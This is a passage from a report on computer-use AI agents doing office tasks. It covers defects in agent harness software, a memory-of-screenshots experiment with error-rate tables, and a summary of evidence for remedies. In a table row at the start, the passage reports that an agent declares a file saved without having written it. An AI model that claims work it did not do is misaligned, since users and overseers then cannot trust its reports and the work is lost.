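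| Declares a file saved without writing it | gemini-browser | The work is missing | Check that the file exists |

The first defect misplaces clicks, much as an error in converting coordinate formats does. On a 2560 by 1440 display showing a sheet with cells of 64 by 20 pixels, a click meant for the centre of the screen would land five columns and nine rows away.

The most common defect was a missing progress check, which affected 65% of the programs. Without one, an agent can run out of steps repeating an action that does nothing, as one did when it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. Also, 63% of the programs couldn't handle some of the model's commands because of their format. One crashed because the model wrote "x=331 y=79" without a comma.

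These percentages count programs, not tasks, so they don't measure how often a user would encounter each defect. Most of the programs were also less than a year old, and commercial products may be more robust.

Shao and colleagues built a tool that searches a program's source code for missing safeguards. On 20 further programs, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real, and missed 26 others. Developers would have to rule out the 64 false alarms, but that is still quicker than finding the defects one failed task at a time. The researchers did not measure how much agents improve once the defects are fixed. The benefit could be large for a program with a serious defect and close to zero for one that already works well.

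### Does it help to remember earlier screenshots?

An agent might find a hidden panel if it has seen someone open it before. Choi and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. They gave the model screenshots and actions from recordings of similar tasks so it could copy the relevant steps.

The experiment compared four setups. The first had no memory, the second supplied full screenshots, and the third supplied only the part of each screenshot around the relevant action. The fourth also limited the search to recordings that matched the current subtask and added examples of how to recover from errors. The table shows each setup's success rate and the percentage of its failures with each type of error.

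| Setup | Tasks completed | Misread the screen | Missed a hidden operation | Missed the target | Wrong plan or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18.3 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 | 82.6 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 | 75.0 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| Cropped, with narrower search and recovery examples | 27.2 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 67.1 |

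The agent's success rate was slightly higher with full screenshots. They helped it understand where it was but made it worse at finding hidden commands and hitting targets, which the overall rate doesn't show. The researchers think the extra pictures distracted it with irrelevant details.

In one Impress task, the agent had to add a "Dissolve" transition to the first slide, which requires opening a panel from a small icon on the right. Without memory, it looked in the Slide menu. With a full screenshot from an earlier job, it tried to click the icon but missed. With a cropped picture of the icon, it clicked the icon successfully.

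Cropping accounts for most of the gain in completed tasks. Misreading fell sharply only with the final setup. That setup also has a component that detects errors during the task, so better memory may not be the only cause.

It is unclear whether a strong model would benefit from memory. GPT-5.4-mini completed fewer than one task in five without it, while the best models of 2026 complete more than four in five. Another limitation is that an AI model labelled the errors. On WebForge, the success rate was 2% (one task in 50) with or without memory. Text memories have also had mixed results. In *UFO2*, summaries of the agent's past successes raised the success rate in three of four comparisons but lowered it from 25.3% to 20.8% in the fourth.

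### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

| Remedy | Kinds of error it mainly addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Pointing, reading | Strong for large models from 2024 and 2025 on single steps, weak for newer ones. It can hurt small models. |
| Zooming | Reading, pointing | Strong on single targets, weak on whole Office tasks |
| Training on Office screens | Pointing | Strong for small models on familiar kinds of document |
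| Keyboard commands and typed cell addresses | Pointing | Weak and mostly indirect |
| Ready-made Office commands | Path, pointing, checking | Moderate for saving steps, weak for success rates |
| Free use of code | Reading, path, pointing | Strong on short tasks, at a half to a third of the cost |
| Recalculating and rereading the file | Entry, checking | Moderate. One company measured a small gain in its own product. |
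| Comparing the file before and after | Pointing, tracking, checking | No measured effect |
| Repairs to the software around the model | All six kinds | Strong that the defects exist, but no measured effect on success |
| Memory of cropped screenshots | Reading, path | Moderate for one weak model |
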